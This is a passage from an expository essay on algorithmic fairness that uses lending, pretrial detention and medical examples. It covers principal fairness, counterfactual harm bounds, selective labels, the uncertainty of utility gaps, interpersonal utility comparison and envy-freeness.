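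The lending example already uses a potential outcome, because its good state is that the applicant *would* repay if she got a loan. The judge's records are misleading because they classify imprisoned people by what happened after prison. If we instead define the good state as committing no new crime if released, the judge released 60 of 60 such people in group A and 40 of 60 in group B. Imai and Jiang credit this correction to Coston and colleagues, who call it counterfactual equalized odds and define the state by the outcome without any intervention.

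### A minimum for each person

Blandin and Kash define fairness by whether people reach a minimum utility, m. Their first definition requires equal shares of each group to reach it:

P(u ≥ m | A) = P(u ≥ m | B)

The second definition requires the same, but only among people for whom some available decision meets two conditions: it gives the person at least m, and the decision-maker's loss from it is no more than a fixed amount. For the judge, these are the people who would not reoffend if released, so this definition also compares 60 of 60 with 40 of 60. Because this depends on what would happen after release, the judge can't remove someone from the comparison by imprisoning her.

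Blandin and Kash mention averages as an alternative to a minimum, but warn that a few extreme cases could dominate them. Suppose one more applicant in group B got a loan and started a business worth 160 to her. Under the lender's threshold of 0.8, this would raise the group's average from 1.6 to 3.2 and close the utility gap, although nobody else in the group would be better off. With a minimum, she would count as only one person among a hundred. A minimum also requires less information, because we only need to know whether an outcome is good enough.

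But a great deal then depends on where the minimum is. Under the same threshold, the lending example gives these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a utility of at least 0 | 96% | 98% |
| Share with a utility of at least 10 | 36% | 18% |
| Average utility | 3.2 | 1.6 |

With a minimum of 0, group B is ahead, because only borrowers who default fall below it and group B has fewer borrowers. With a minimum of 10, group A is well ahead. Neither version measures how far below the minimum a person falls, so a default in which a borrower loses her home counts the same as one in which she pays a few late fees.

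The second definition has a similar difficulty with the cost limit. Blandin and Kash use expected benefits and costs, given a person's relevant attributes. If those attributes include whether the applicant would repay, a loan serves both parties exactly when she would, and the definition reduces to equal opportunity. The lender fails it, because it accepts 36/70 of the applicants who would repay in group A and 18/58 in group B. If the attributes include only her chance of repaying, a loan serves both parties when that chance is 0.9. The lender accepts all such applicants in both groups, so it passes.

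Applicants with a 0.7 chance enter the comparison only if the limit allows an expected cost of 0.5 per loan. The shares with a worthwhile loan are then 40/80 in group A and 20/60 in group B, and the lender fails again. A limit of zero means an applicant has no claim to a loan unless the lender profits from it. That may be acceptable for a private bank, but a regulator judging the bank's threshold can't just assume it.

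The two definitions also cover decisions that have no simple good state. Blandin and Kash give the example of drawing electoral districts, where how well a voter is represented depends on who else is in her district. A table with four cells per person can't describe this, but we can still ask what share of each group reaches a minimum level of representation.

### Equal treatment within each type

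Imai and Jiang use all four types. Their criterion, principal fairness, requires people of the same type to have the same chance of each decision, whatever their group:

P(accept | type, A) = P(accept | type, B)

The type is the claim differentiator in principal fairness. Suppose that, for every type, acceptance and rejection have different utilities, and each of these utilities is the same in both groups. Then principal fairness holds exactly when people of the same type have the same average utility in both groups.

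In their numerical example, each group has 500 arrestees, and the judge detains the same share of each type in both groups:

| Type | Share detained in both groups | Arrestees in A | Arrestees in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 20% | 150 | 200 |
| Preventable | 50% | 140 | 160 |
| Backlash | 50% | 60 | 40 |
| Dangerous | 80% | 150 | 100 |

The judge detains 50 per cent of people in A and 44 per cent in B. Of the people who committed a new crime, the judge had detained 60 per cent in A and 50 per cent in B. Acceptance parity and equalized odds therefore fail, although the judge treats each type identically. Counterfactual equalized odds fails too, because dangerous people make up a larger share of those who would commit a crime if released in A than in B. If each of the four types were as common in A as in B, principal fairness would imply all of these criteria.

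In the example, the judge detains 80 per cent of the dangerous arrestees, who will commit a new crime whether or not they are detained, but only half of the preventable ones, whose crimes detention would stop. This may be a poor use of detention, but it still satisfies principal fairness, which compares only people of the same type in different groups.

Nobody can observe an arrestee's type, because only one of her two outcomes happens. To estimate how common each type is, Imai and Jiang assume that the data include all the information the judge used. They also assume monotonicity, which means that detention never causes anyone to commit a crime. Suppose that 50 of 100 arrestees would commit a new crime if the judge released everyone, and 20 would if the judge detained everyone. Under monotonicity, 50 are safe, 30 are preventable and 20 are dangerous. Without it, the same totals could come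 from 30 safe, 50 preventable, 20 backlash and no dangerous arrestees.

Monotonicity thus rules out the people in Blandin and Kash's example. The assumption is reasonable where detention mainly keeps people off the streets, but not where it makes them lose their jobs and homes. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) applies principal fairness to the decisions of judges who may receive a risk score before a pretrial hearing. It measures the largest difference between groups within each type, with and without the score. If the score makes decisions fairer for a type, that difference should shrink.

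Like the ordinary criteria, principal fairness can require a decision-maker to give up a single threshold. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) proves that, for almost every distribution of people, any rule that satisfies equalized odds is worse than some other rule, even in the view of decision-makers who disagree about how much to value different goals. A similar proof covers a version of principal fairness. A supporter could accept this loss for the sake of equal treatment, but would then need a reason to think that the types mark real differences in what people can claim.

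### Is doing harm worse than withholding help?

Doctors often hold that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, represent this view with potential outcomes. If a treatment saves someone who would otherwise have died, it gains g. If it kills someone who would otherwise have survived, it loses l, which may be larger than g. For people whose outcome is the same either way, only the cost of the treatment matters. Leaving that cost aside, the total gain from treating everyone is

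g × (number helped − number harmed) − (l − g) × number harmed

The second term is zero if helping and harming count equally. If harm counts for more, we need to know how many people the treatment harms, not just how many more it helps than harms.

Consider the 40 applicants in group B with a 0.7 chance of repaying. Suppose that those who would repay a loan would be solvent a year later and those who would default would not, so 28 would be solvent with a loan. If the lender refused them all, 24 would be solvent. A loan therefore helps four more people than it harms, but the number harmed could be anything from 0 to 12:

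| | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Solvent either way | 24 | 12 |
| Solvent only with a loan | 4 | 16 |
| Solvent only without a loan | 0 | 12 |
| Insolvent either way | 12 | 0 |

If helping and harming both count as 1, the gain is 4 in both columns. If harm counts as 1.5, the gain is still 4 in the first column but 16 − 18 = −2 in the second. Even with a perfect experiment, the lender could not determine which column describes the applicants. If it gave loans to a random half of a large pool of such applicants and measured how many were solvent in each half, it would learn only the two totals, which are 28 and 24 in both columns.

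This is also a problem for comparing groups. Group A has 40 applicants with the same chance of repaying. If the first column described A and the second described B, then by these utilities loans would benefit one group and harm the other, but no one could detect the difference from any data on solvency.

### What bounds can do

Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate upper and lower limits on the number of people a loan would harm. The upper limit is the number who would be solvent without a loan or the number who would be insolvent with one, whichever is smaller. Here those numbers are 24 and 12, so a loan would harm at most 12 people. The lower limit is the drop in the number of solvent people when everyone gets a loan rather than no one, or zero if that number rises.

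More information about the applicants can narrow the limits on harm. Suppose 20 of the 40 own their homes, and 19 of these would be solvent with a loan and 19 without one. Among the other 20, the numbers are 9 and 5. The loan then harms at most 1 homeowner and 5 others. In that worst case, it harms 6 people and helps 10. If each harm counts as 1.5, the gain is 10 − (6 × 1.5) = 1, so lending is right even then. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) cautions that such information does not guarantee an exact answer. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) derives separate limits for the harm a treatment does directly and the harm it does by changing something else.

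When the bounds leave the decision open, Ben-Michael and colleagues choose the rule with the smallest worst-case loss compared with some alternative, and the result depends on which alternative is used. Without the information about homes, lending could turn out up to 2 worse than refusing, and refusing up to 4 worse than lending. A lender therefore refuses if its baseline is refusal and lends if its baseline is lending. It could also compare each decision with whichever would have been best. The largest regret is then 2 for lending and 4 for refusing, so the lender lends.

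Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to right heart catheterization, a diagnostic procedure in which doctors insert a tube into the artery that leads to the lungs. The data cover 5,735 intensive-care patients, of whom 2,184 had the procedure. On average, the procedure appeared to raise the 30-day death rate by 4.5 percentage points. The researchers counted a life saved as 1 and varied the weight of a death caused from 0.5 to 2.

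The recommendations varied widely over this range. One version of the rule used only a patient's estimated chance of survival and whether she had asked doctors not to resuscitate her. With equal weights, it recommended catheterization for patients who had made no such request and whose chance of survival was below 50 per cent. With the lowest weight on harm and always treating as the baseline, it recommended the procedure for almost everyone without such a request and most of those with one. With a high weight on harm and never treating as the baseline, it recommended the procedure for nobody. In a version that used more clinical information, treating almost no one could leave up to 25 per cent of patients without help they needed, and treating almost everyone could harm up to 30 per cent. These percentages are worst cases, and they are valid only if the records include every important difference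 between the patients, because doctors had not chosen at random whom to treat.

### Are such utilities coherent?

Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil objected in 2025 that counting harm more heavily than benefit can lead to absurd choices. In their example, a person must play Russian roulette with either a one in six or a one in seven chance of dying. If the results of the two games are independent, the safer game saves her in 6 of 42 cases where the other would have killed her, and kills her in 5 of 42 cases where the other would have spared her. If a life the safer game saves counts half as much as a death it causes, this weighting implies that she should choose the more dangerous game.

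Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the same numbers make sense in another setting. Suppose 86 per cent of arrestees would avoid rearrest if a judge demanded cash bail, and 83 per cent if the judge released them. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest in about 14 per cent of cases and causes one in about 12 per cent. A judge who thinks it worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it could reasonably prefer release.

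Koch and colleagues also prove that these utilities can satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, provided the gambles are over both what happens and what would have happened otherwise. If the gambles are only over what happens, the same preferences can violate the axioms. The proof shows that the preferences can be coherent, but not that they are reasonable, since someone who chose the more dangerous game could be just as coherent. An applicant who doesn't know her type and cares only about being solvent would want the loan that raises her chance of solvency from 0.6 to 0.7. So the extra weight on harm seems to belong more in the lender's or a regulator's utilities than in hers. She might also give harm extra weight if she expected to regret a loan that ruined her, and Koch and colleagues show that such regret can explain choices like those in Allais's example.

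*Counterfactual Harm* describes a different problem that arises with three or more treatments. Suppose a third of patients do best on Z and worst on X, a third do best on Y and worst on Z, and a third do best on X and worst on Y. Switching from X to Y harms a third of the patients and helps the rest, as does switching from Y to Z or from Z back to X. A doctor who switched whenever that helped more patients than it harmed would cycle through the treatments forever. This problem doesn't arise when the only options are to accept or reject.

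However, data can determine the average of such a utility in every population only if the utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome, according to an earlier proof that Koch and colleagues rely on. The data must also include everything that influenced both the decisions and the outcomes. When there are only two possible decisions, a utility of this form always leads to the same rules as some ordinary utility table. So if a lender's concern about harm would lead to rules that no ordinary table would give, the lender can't estimate the average utility it is trying to maximise without further assumptions.

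Sums of this kind can still affect comparisons between groups. One such sum is the utility a person gains from a loan over a refusal, and comparing groups by this gain can give a different utility gap from comparing them by utility levels. An experiment can estimate the average gain in each group even if it doesn't show how many people the loans harmed.

### When the lender never learns the outcome

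A lender cares about a single outcome, whether an applicant would repay, but it never learns this about the people it refuses. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that are undefined unless the person is accepted. The lending example treats repayment as hidden, because each applicant has a chance of repaying whether or not she gets the loan.

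Leaving out the refused applicants can make almost any rule look fair. With the threshold of 0.8, the average utility among borrowers is 8 in both groups, so the gap of 1.6 disappears. Among the borrowers who repaid, the acceptance rate is 100 per cent in both groups, so equal opportunity also seems to hold. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns of the same mistake in measuring accuracy. If judges deny bail to people who would not have reoffended, accuracy among those released overstates how well the judges decide.

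Bounds are again possible, but they can be very wide. In group A, 36 borrowers repay and the lender refuses 60 people, so between 36 and 96 people would repay if accepted. The acceptance rate among them is between 38 and 100 per cent. In group B, the same calculation gives a range from 18 to 100 per cent.

The lender could instead predict the missing repayments from the ones it has seen, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proposes. This usually requires that accepted and rejected applicants with the same recorded features would repay equally often. This assumption would fail if loan officers rejected people because of signs of trouble they noticed in interviews but didn't write down. The prediction also requires past loans to similar people, so a lender that has only accepted its safest applicants has no evidence about the rest.

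### A table with three cells

Fadina and Schmidt avoid the missing outcomes by merging the two cells for rejected people. For the lender's threshold, this leaves three rows, all of which the lender can count:

| Outcome | Utility | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted and repays | +10 | 36% | 18% |
| Accepted and defaults | −10 | 4% | 2% |
| Refused | 0 | 60% | 80% |

The averages are still 3.2 and 1.6, because a refusal is worth the same to every applicant.

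The merged table is less accurate when the value of a refusal depends on the hidden state. Suppose a refusal is worth −2 to someone who would have repaid and 0 to someone who would have defaulted. In group A, 34 of the 60 refused applicants would have repaid, so an average refusal is worth −1.13. In group B, 40 of 80 would have repaid, so the average is −1. A single value would fit both groups only if the same share of refused applicants in each would have repaid, which the lender can't check.

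A lender can't observe whether refused applicants would have repaid, but it can find out how they fared. By surveying them a year later, it could estimate the value of a refusal separately for each group. That would be enough to compare the groups' average utilities, but not to apply a criterion such as equal opportunity, which compares only people who would have repaid.

### How uncertain is the gap?

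Even the shares in the merged table are estimates when they come from a sample. Fadina and Schmidt replace each probability with an interval and calculate the largest gap that the intervals allow. With three cells, the earlier formula for the gap loses its middle term, which leaves two products:

[u(accept, good) − u(accept, bad)] × difference in P(accept, good)
+ [u(accept, bad) − u(reject)] × difference in P(accept)

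The upper bound uses the top of each interval for the standard group and the bottom for the protected group. This makes both probability differences as large as possible, but it gives the largest gap only if neither bracket is negative.

They state this condition, but it fails whenever a bad acceptance is worse than a refusal, as in their own mortgage example. The buyer is 30,000 worse off after a default than after a refusal, so the second bracket is −30,000. It is −60,000 in their college example with student debt, and −10 in the lending example.

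To correct the bound, we swap the ends of the intervals wherever the bracket is negative. Suppose that every probability in the mortgage example is uncertain by 0.01 in either direction:

| | Standard group | Protected group |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and repays | 0.75 to 0.77 | 0.71 to 0.73 |
| Accepted | 0.79 to 0.81 | 0.79 to 0.81 |

The first product is at most 150,000 × (0.77 − 0.71) = 9,000. Without the swap, the second is −30,000 × (0.81 − 0.79) = −600, and the supposed upper bound is 8,400. With the swap, it is −30,000 × (0.79 − 0.81) = +600, and the bound is 9,600. The corresponding lower bound is 3,000 − 600 = 2,400, so the gap of 6,000 could be anywhere from 2,400 to 9,600.

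The corrected bound is valid but often much too wide, because it treats the errors in the two probabilities as if they were unrelated. When a sample has unusually many borrowers who repay, the acceptance rate tends to be high too, and the errors partly cancel out. In the lending example with 100 applicants from each group, the usual 95 per cent intervals for the four probabilities would put the gap between −3.5 and 6.7. A better method is to record each applicant's utility as +10, −10 or 0 and calculate an interval for the difference between the two groups' averages, which gives 0.25 to 2.95 for the same sample. With 1,000 applicants from each group, the interval would be about 1.2 to 2.0.

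A larger sample would not reduce the uncertainty about hidden outcomes. Suppose again that refusal reduces utility by 2 for anyone who would have repaid, and that the lender has no idea how many of the refused applicants those are. Group A's average could then be up to 1.2 lower and group B's up to 1.6 lower, so the gap could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.2. To narrow that range, the lender could accept a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse. But those with a 0.3 chance of repaying would lose 4 each on average, so the lender would harm some applicants to find out whether it treats their group fairly.

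## Where do the numbers come from, and can they be compared between people?

The applicants' utilities in the lending example, +10 for a repaid loan and −10 for a default, are invented. A lender could estimate real ones from financial outcomes, health measures, people's choices between gambles, or surveys. Whichever it used, it would have to assume that a utility of 10 for an applicant in group A represents the same benefit as a utility of 10 for an applicant in group B, and the theory behind the numbers doesn't support that assumption.

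### Money, healthy years and gambles

Money is the easiest to observe, but the figures depend on the accounting. In their mortgage example, Fadina and Schmidt suppose that a house bought for 300,000 is worth 400,000 after ten years, or 250,000 if the buyer defaults and has to sell. They subtract the buyer's own 90,000 to get 310,000 and 160,000. A refused buyer earns 200,000, keeps the 90,000 and pays 100,000 in rent, which leaves 190,000. They therefore subtract the 90,000 for accepted buyers but not for refused ones. If they subtracted it for everyone, a refusal would be worth 100,000, and a default would leave the buyer 60,000 better off than a refusal instead of 30,000 worse off. The buyer would then have no threshold, because a mortgage would be better for her than a refusal whatever her chance of repaying. The gap of 6,000 at equal acceptance rates would not change, since it depends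 only on the difference between repaying and defaulting.

These figures also leave out the harm of having to leave one's home. In medicine, a common unit for harms other than lost money is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which is the loss of one year in full health. A person's total is the years she loses by dying early plus the years she loses to illness or disability. Baumann and colleagues use DALYs for their invented cancer drug, where a year of side effects counts as 0.8. By convention, a DALY counts the same whoever loses it, so losses can be compared between patients. But DALYs measure only health, so the figure would still be 0.8 if the side effects also made a patient lose her job.

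Choices between gambles can reflect everything a person cares about, but they mix the value of an outcome with her attitude to risk. Suppose Nora would take a loan only if her chance of repaying it were at least 0.5, and Ruth only if hers were at least 0.8. If being refused has a utility of 0 and repaying has a utility of +10 for both, then defaulting has a utility of −10 for Nora and −40 for Ruth. Perhaps a default would hurt Ruth more, or she may dislike risk more. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, report that the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark both thought one needs a separate argument before treating such numbers as levels of well-being.

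### Asking other people

Surveys can ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. Fleurbaey and Zuber point out that using the answers as utilities assumes that different people's perceptions are comparable, which is far from obvious. Two applicants who both answer 7 out of 10 may not be equally well off.

Other surveys ask people what a decision is worth to someone else. Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2019), in *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions...*, recruited 90 people through an online marketplace for small tasks and asked each of them 55 questions about imaginary defendants based on the COMPAS data. Five questions asked which features may fairly influence a decision. In 25 others, participants compared two defendants and chose the one who deserved more leniency. In the remaining 25, they also saw whether an algorithm had labelled each defendant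 high-risk, and chose the one who would benefit more from the resulting decision. The researchers then estimated the weights that best explained each participant's choices. On average, these were:

| Feature of the defendant | Weight in what she deserves | Weight in how much she benefits |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk label | not included | −0.43 |
| Reoffends within two years | −0.41 | −0.18 |
| Charged with a felony | −0.46 | −0.09 |
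| Each prior conviction | −0.25 | −0.08 |
| Male | −0.19 | −0.07 |
| Under 25 | +0.13 | +0.09 |
| Not white | +0.11 | +0.06 |

If a low-risk label means release, the last column implies a utility table for defendants. Setting release with no new crime at 0 makes release followed by a new crime −0.18. Detention is −0.43 for someone who would not reoffend and −0.61 for someone who would. Release is therefore better by 0.43 in both states, so there is no acceptance threshold. But the method guarantees this result because it adds up the weights. Such a sum can't represent a decision that helps people in one state and harms them in the other, such as granting a loan.

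Most participants considered race and gender morally irrelevant when asked directly, yet on average they gave weight to both in their choices. Liberals thought non-white defendants deserved more leniency, while conservatives gave race a weight close to 0. Younger participants favoured young defendants, and older ones slightly favoured older defendants. Since 65 per cent of the sample was liberal, compared with 33 per cent of Americans, a representative sample would probably have produced different averages. Yaghini and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and don't recommend settling moral questions by average opinion. Defendants themselves might also give different answers about what release is worth to them.

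### Trading equity against efficiency

Surveys can also ask how a benefit should be spread between groups. Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, worked with GetCalFresh, an online service that helps Californians apply for food stamps. The service finds applicants through Google ads, and reaching Spanish speakers costs more. In San Diego County, 23 per cent of adults below the poverty line mainly speak Spanish. The researchers estimated what the daily budget of about 400 dollars would achieve there:

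| Share of budget spent on English ads | English-speaking applicants | Spanish-speaking applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36 | 3 |
| 80% | 30 | 5 |
| 0% | 7 | 13 |

They surveyed 1,532 American Democrats and Republicans. Each respondent compared six ways of spending the budget, two at a time, at one of five cost ratios. Two of the ratios came from real ad campaigns, in which reaching one Spanish speaker cost as much as reaching three or six English speakers. The main results come from the 626 respondents who saw these two ratios, adjusted to match the US population. At a ratio of six, an estimated 27 per cent of Democrats and 48 per cent of Republicans preferred the option with the most applicants. At a ratio of three, the estimates were 26 and 46 per cent. The others were willing to give up some applicants to reach more Spanish speakers.

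Yet most respondents in both parties gave the opposite answer when a simpler question asked them to choose between helping one Spanish speaker and helping three or six English speakers. But the two questions sometimes offered different tradeoffs. In the table above, which is for the ratio of six, helping one more Spanish speaker means helping only about 2.9 fewer English speakers, so the simpler question at that ratio offered a much worse tradeoff.

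Another explanation, from Koenecke and colleagues, is that people seem to care about the mix of applicants as well as the number. Someone who attached a fixed value to each kind of applicant would always prefer one of the extremes, but many people chose something in between. If they do care about the mix, their answers are about the distribution rule, and we can't use them to fill in a utility table.

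The researchers could not afford to translate the survey into Spanish or aim it at food stamp recipients, whose views they consider essential. Another reason for caution is that, according to the 2023 article *Effectiveness, efficiency, and equity tradeoffs in public programs*, people generally judge such programmes intuitively, without explicit trade-offs, and how they receive information is likely to affect their judgement. GetCalFresh nevertheless changed its spending to bring the share of Spanish speakers roughly into line with the 23 per cent.

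### Is one person's 10 worth another's?

Even perfect answers from Nora and Ruth would not make their utilities comparable. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the zero and unit of each person's scale are arbitrary, so utilities of −10 for defaulting and +2.5 for repaying fit Ruth's choices just as well as −40 and +10. If each of them has a 0.9 chance of repaying, Nora's expected gain in utility from a loan is 8, while Ruth's is 1.25 on the first scale and 5 on the second.

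The utility gap depends on the same arbitrary choice. Suppose we multiply the utilities of everyone in group B by k. Under the lender's threshold of 0.8, the average utility is then 3.2 in group A and 1.6k in group B. Group A has the higher average if k is less than 2, and group B does if k is more than 2. We can't work out what k should be from the choices applicants make for themselves.

Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, explains why this troubles economists. They use utility to explain choices, and for choices without risk they need only the order of a person's preferences. Any numbers that keep that order work equally well, so the amounts mean nothing even for one person. Adding up different people's utilities is then "indefensible as it stands".

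Gambles give the amounts a meaning for one person, but Arrow at first denied that this had anything to do with welfare. He took the connection more seriously after William Vickrey and John Harsanyi argued that someone with an equal chance of being anyone in society would judge a policy by her average utility. Still, Arrow accepts Rawls's point that people with different preferences would calculate different averages.

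Maximin also requires comparing people, because we have to identify the worst-off person. Arrow notes that this requires only ranking them, not a common unit. But when we apply maximin to groups, we need a common unit even to find the worse-off group, because a group's average adds up its members' utilities.

Giving up comparisons altogether also creates a problem. Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of mild conditions. Blackorby and Bossert argue that the most promising way to avoid this result is to use richer information about well-being, including comparisons between people.

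### Choosing a common scale

The simplest response is to give everyone the same utility table. Fadina and Schmidt describe their utilities as common benchmark values, which don't imply that everyone experiences an outcome in the same way. They could instead average individual values within each group and cell, but this would take more data, and some of their results might fail if the averages differed between groups. Arrow regards assuming that everyone has the same utilities as dodging the problem. But a regulator can defend a shared table as a policy, counting a default as −10 for every applicant in order to treat them alike.

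Another response is to scale each person's utilities so that her worst outcome is 0 and her best is 1. A refusal is then worth 0.5 to Nora and 0.8 to Ruth. Defenders consider this fair because it treats everybody's best outcome as equally important. But on this scale, someone borrowing for a second car has as much at stake as someone who could lose her home. Arrow also objected that adding a new option can change a person's best or worst outcome, and so change how society ranks the existing options.

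Fleurbaey and Zuber propose aligning the scales at the poverty line instead. They assign everyone at the line the same utility and the same gain in utility from a little extra money. If people are averse to risk, anyone below the line then gains more from an extra dollar than anyone above it. With 0–1 scaling, a very cautious person just below the line can have a weaker claim than a bolder person just above it.

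One can also compare people by what they have instead of how they feel about it. Rawls proposed a list of primary goods, such as income and liberty, which people need whatever their plans. By this measure, in Arrow's example, someone content with water and soy flour and someone desperate without vintage claret and plovers' eggs are equally well off if their incomes are equal. That seems reasonable, but an equal income doesn't make a person equally well off if, in another of Arrow's examples, she is a haemophiliac who needs treatment costing about 4,000 dollars a year to be nearly as safe from bleeding as other people. Adding health to the list would help, but someone would then have to decide how much income a given amount of health is worth, which brings back the problem of comparing people.

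Sen suggested looking at what people are able to do and be with their resources, which he called their capabilities. Baumann and colleagues mention capabilities as a reason to give each group its own utility table. Suppose two people, one of them from group B, each borrow money for the same delivery van. If customers avoid drivers from group B, the borrower from that group has less chance of earning a living with the van. A capability measure would count this difference, although someone still has to choose which capabilities to include and how to weight them.

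### Tests of envy

Tests of envy need no common scale, because each person compares decisions only by her own utilities. *Envy-Free Classification* (2018) defines a rule as envy-free if nobody prefers another person's chances of acceptance and rejection to her own:

u(x, h(x)) ≥ u(x, h(x′)) for all people x and x′

Here h(x) is the set of chances that the rule gives to x, and u(x, h(x)) is her expected utility from them.

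Under the lender's threshold of 0.8, the 80 applicants with a 0.7 chance of repaying envy the 60 who get loans. Those with a 0.3 chance don't, because a loan would leave them worse off. The applicants' threshold of 0.5 removes all envy, but so does refusing everyone, so this test also permits levelling down. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) gives the simplest case, in which two people want the same item and the only way to avoid envy is to give it to neither.

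With money for only 60 loans, the lender could avoid envy by drawing lots among the 140 applicants who would gain from one. Each would have a 43 per cent chance of a loan. The total expected gain would be 343, compared with 480 if the 60 safest applicants got the loans. But anyone who rejects comparisons between people can't object to the lower total, since calculating a total requires comparing their gains. Chavas and Coggins (1993), in *On Fairness and Welfare Analysis Under Uncertainty*, find the absence of envy attractive because it involves no such comparisons, but note that efficient outcomes are not always free of envy.

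*Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) applies the idea to groups. A rule passes if nobody, knowing her own characteristics, would prefer to belong to a different group when the algorithm classifies her. For the lender, this test gives the same results as benefit fairness, which compares people with the same expected benefit. A single threshold passes even though it leaves a utility gap of 1.6. Accepting 40 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B closes the gap but fails the test.

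We have to compare utilities between people again once we measure how much envy there is. *Envy-Free Classification* defines an approximate version of envy-freeness that tolerates a small share of pairs in which one person envies the other by more than a set amount. Under the lender's threshold, if we draw two applicants at random, the first envies the second 12 per cent of the time, always by 4. To decide whether 4 is small, we need to know how much a difference of 4 matters to each person.

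People may also misreport their utilities. *Fair Division Under Inaccurate Preferences* (2026) proves that if there are enough items for each person, a division that maximises the total of the inaccurate values will probably still be envy-free. This result is of little use for loan decisions, because each applicant gets at most one loan.

### When the same loss costs a poorer person more

Fadina and Schmidt mention that utilities could depend on wealth, and therefore on group, but leave this to later research. A common assumption is that utility rises with the logarithm of wealth. Suppose a loan raises a borrower's wealth by 5,000 if she repays and lowers it by 5,000 if she defaults. Two applicants each have a 0.9 chance of repaying, but one has five times as much money:

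| | Wealth of 50,000 | Wealth of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain in money | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Utility gained by repaying | 0.095 | 0.405 |
| Utility lost by defaulting | 0.105 | 0.693 |
| Acceptance threshold | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Expected gain in utility | 0.075 | 0.296 |

The poorer applicant needs a better chance of repaying before the loan is worth the risk, but when that chance is 0.9, she gains about four times as much from it. Suppose everyone in group A has 50,000 and everyone in group B has 10,000. With the lender's threshold of 0.8, the average gain is 0.030 in A and 0.059 in B, although A gets twice as many loans. Group B is now ahead in gains but still far behind in levels. Taking wealth into account therefore doesn't always make the poorer group look worse treated.

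Measuring utility by willingness to pay has the opposite effect. Suppose a damaged credit record lowers each applicant's utility by 0.1. Each would pay at most 9.5 per cent of her wealth to avoid this, or about 4,800 for the richer applicant and 950 for the poorer one. If these sums were used in the table, the same harm would count one fifth as much for the poorer applicant, only because she has less to spend.

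In the lending example, a default might count as −10 in group A and −2 in group B under this method. The gap under equal acceptance at 40 per cent would then appear to be 0.16 instead of 0.8. If the lender measured the gains from loans the same way, a loan to one of group B's safest applicants would count as 1.6, and a loan to someone in A with a 0.7 chance of repaying would count as 4. With money for 60 loans, a lender that maximised the total of these values would give every loan to group A. The rule that Chavas and Coggins derive is less open to this objection, because it maximises the lowest willingness to pay instead of the total.

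### How wrong can the numbers be?

If nobody can agree on the right utilities, we can still check which conclusions depend on them. Suppose that a default costs the applicant x instead of 10, while a repaid loan is still worth 10 and a refusal 0. When the lender accepts 40 per cent of each group, 36 people in A repay and 4 default, compared with 32 and 8 in B. The gap is

(360 − 4x)/100 − (320 − 8x)/100 = 0.4 + 0.04x

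Group A does better whenever x is zero or more, and its lead grows as defaults become more harmful. The gap would close only at x = −10, where defaulting is as good for the applicant as repaying, which is the assumption behind acceptance parity.

Whether more people in group B should get loans is less certain. A loan to someone with a 0.7 chance of repaying is worth 7 − 0.3x to her, which is positive only if x is below about 23. The table shows the utility gap for three rules, with a minus sign where group B is ahead:

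| Cost of a default, x | Value of a loan at a 0.7 chance | Gap, lender's threshold | Gap, 40% in each group | Gap, 40% in A and 60% in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +7 | 1.8 | 0.4 | −1.0 |
| 10 | +4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 20 | +1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 23.3 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 30 | −2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The three rules differ only in how many loans they give to group B's applicants with a 0.7 chance. These loans narrow the gap when x is below 23.3 and widen it when x is above 23.3, because they then harm the borrowers. A regulator should encourage these loans if most applicants are like Nora, for whom x is 10, and discourage them if most are like Ruth, for whom x is 40 on the same scale. Equal acceptance leaves group B behind in either case.

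Defaults may also harm people in one group more than in the other. If a default lowers utility by 10 in group A and by y in group B, the gap in average utility under equal acceptance is 0.08y, so group B is worse off whenever defaults harm its members at all. But all these calculations assume that a unit of utility is worth the same in both groups. If a default lowers utility by 10 in both groups, equal acceptance gives averages of 3.2 in A and 2.4 in B. If a unit in B were worth a third more than a unit in A, those averages would be equivalent.

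## What kinds of unfairness do outcome utilities leave out?

Even if everyone agreed on the utilities and how to compare them between people, equal averages might not make a lender's decisions fair. Suppose the lender is willing to give up 20 in expected profit, which lets it lend to 40 of the 80 applicants with a 0.7 chance of repaying. It could give all 40 loans to group B, or it could draw lots among the 80, which would give each group about 20 loans.

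| | All 40 loans to B | Lottery among the 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility in A | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Average utility in B | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Total gain to applicants | 640 | 640 |
| Lender's total | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a loan for someone in A with a 0.7 chance of repaying | 0% | 50% |
| The same for someone in B | 100% | 50% |

The first rule closes the utility gap, and the second treats applicants alike if they have the same chance of repaying. A rule that did both would have to refuse everyone with a 0.9 chance, because group A has twice as many of these applicants and lending to them on equal terms always leaves A with higher utility.

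### Different cut-offs for the same chance

The first rule is unfair by Guion's definition, which requires equal treatment for people with equal chances of success. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that Thorndike already saw that fairness to individuals in this sense and fairness to groups "will always be in conflict".

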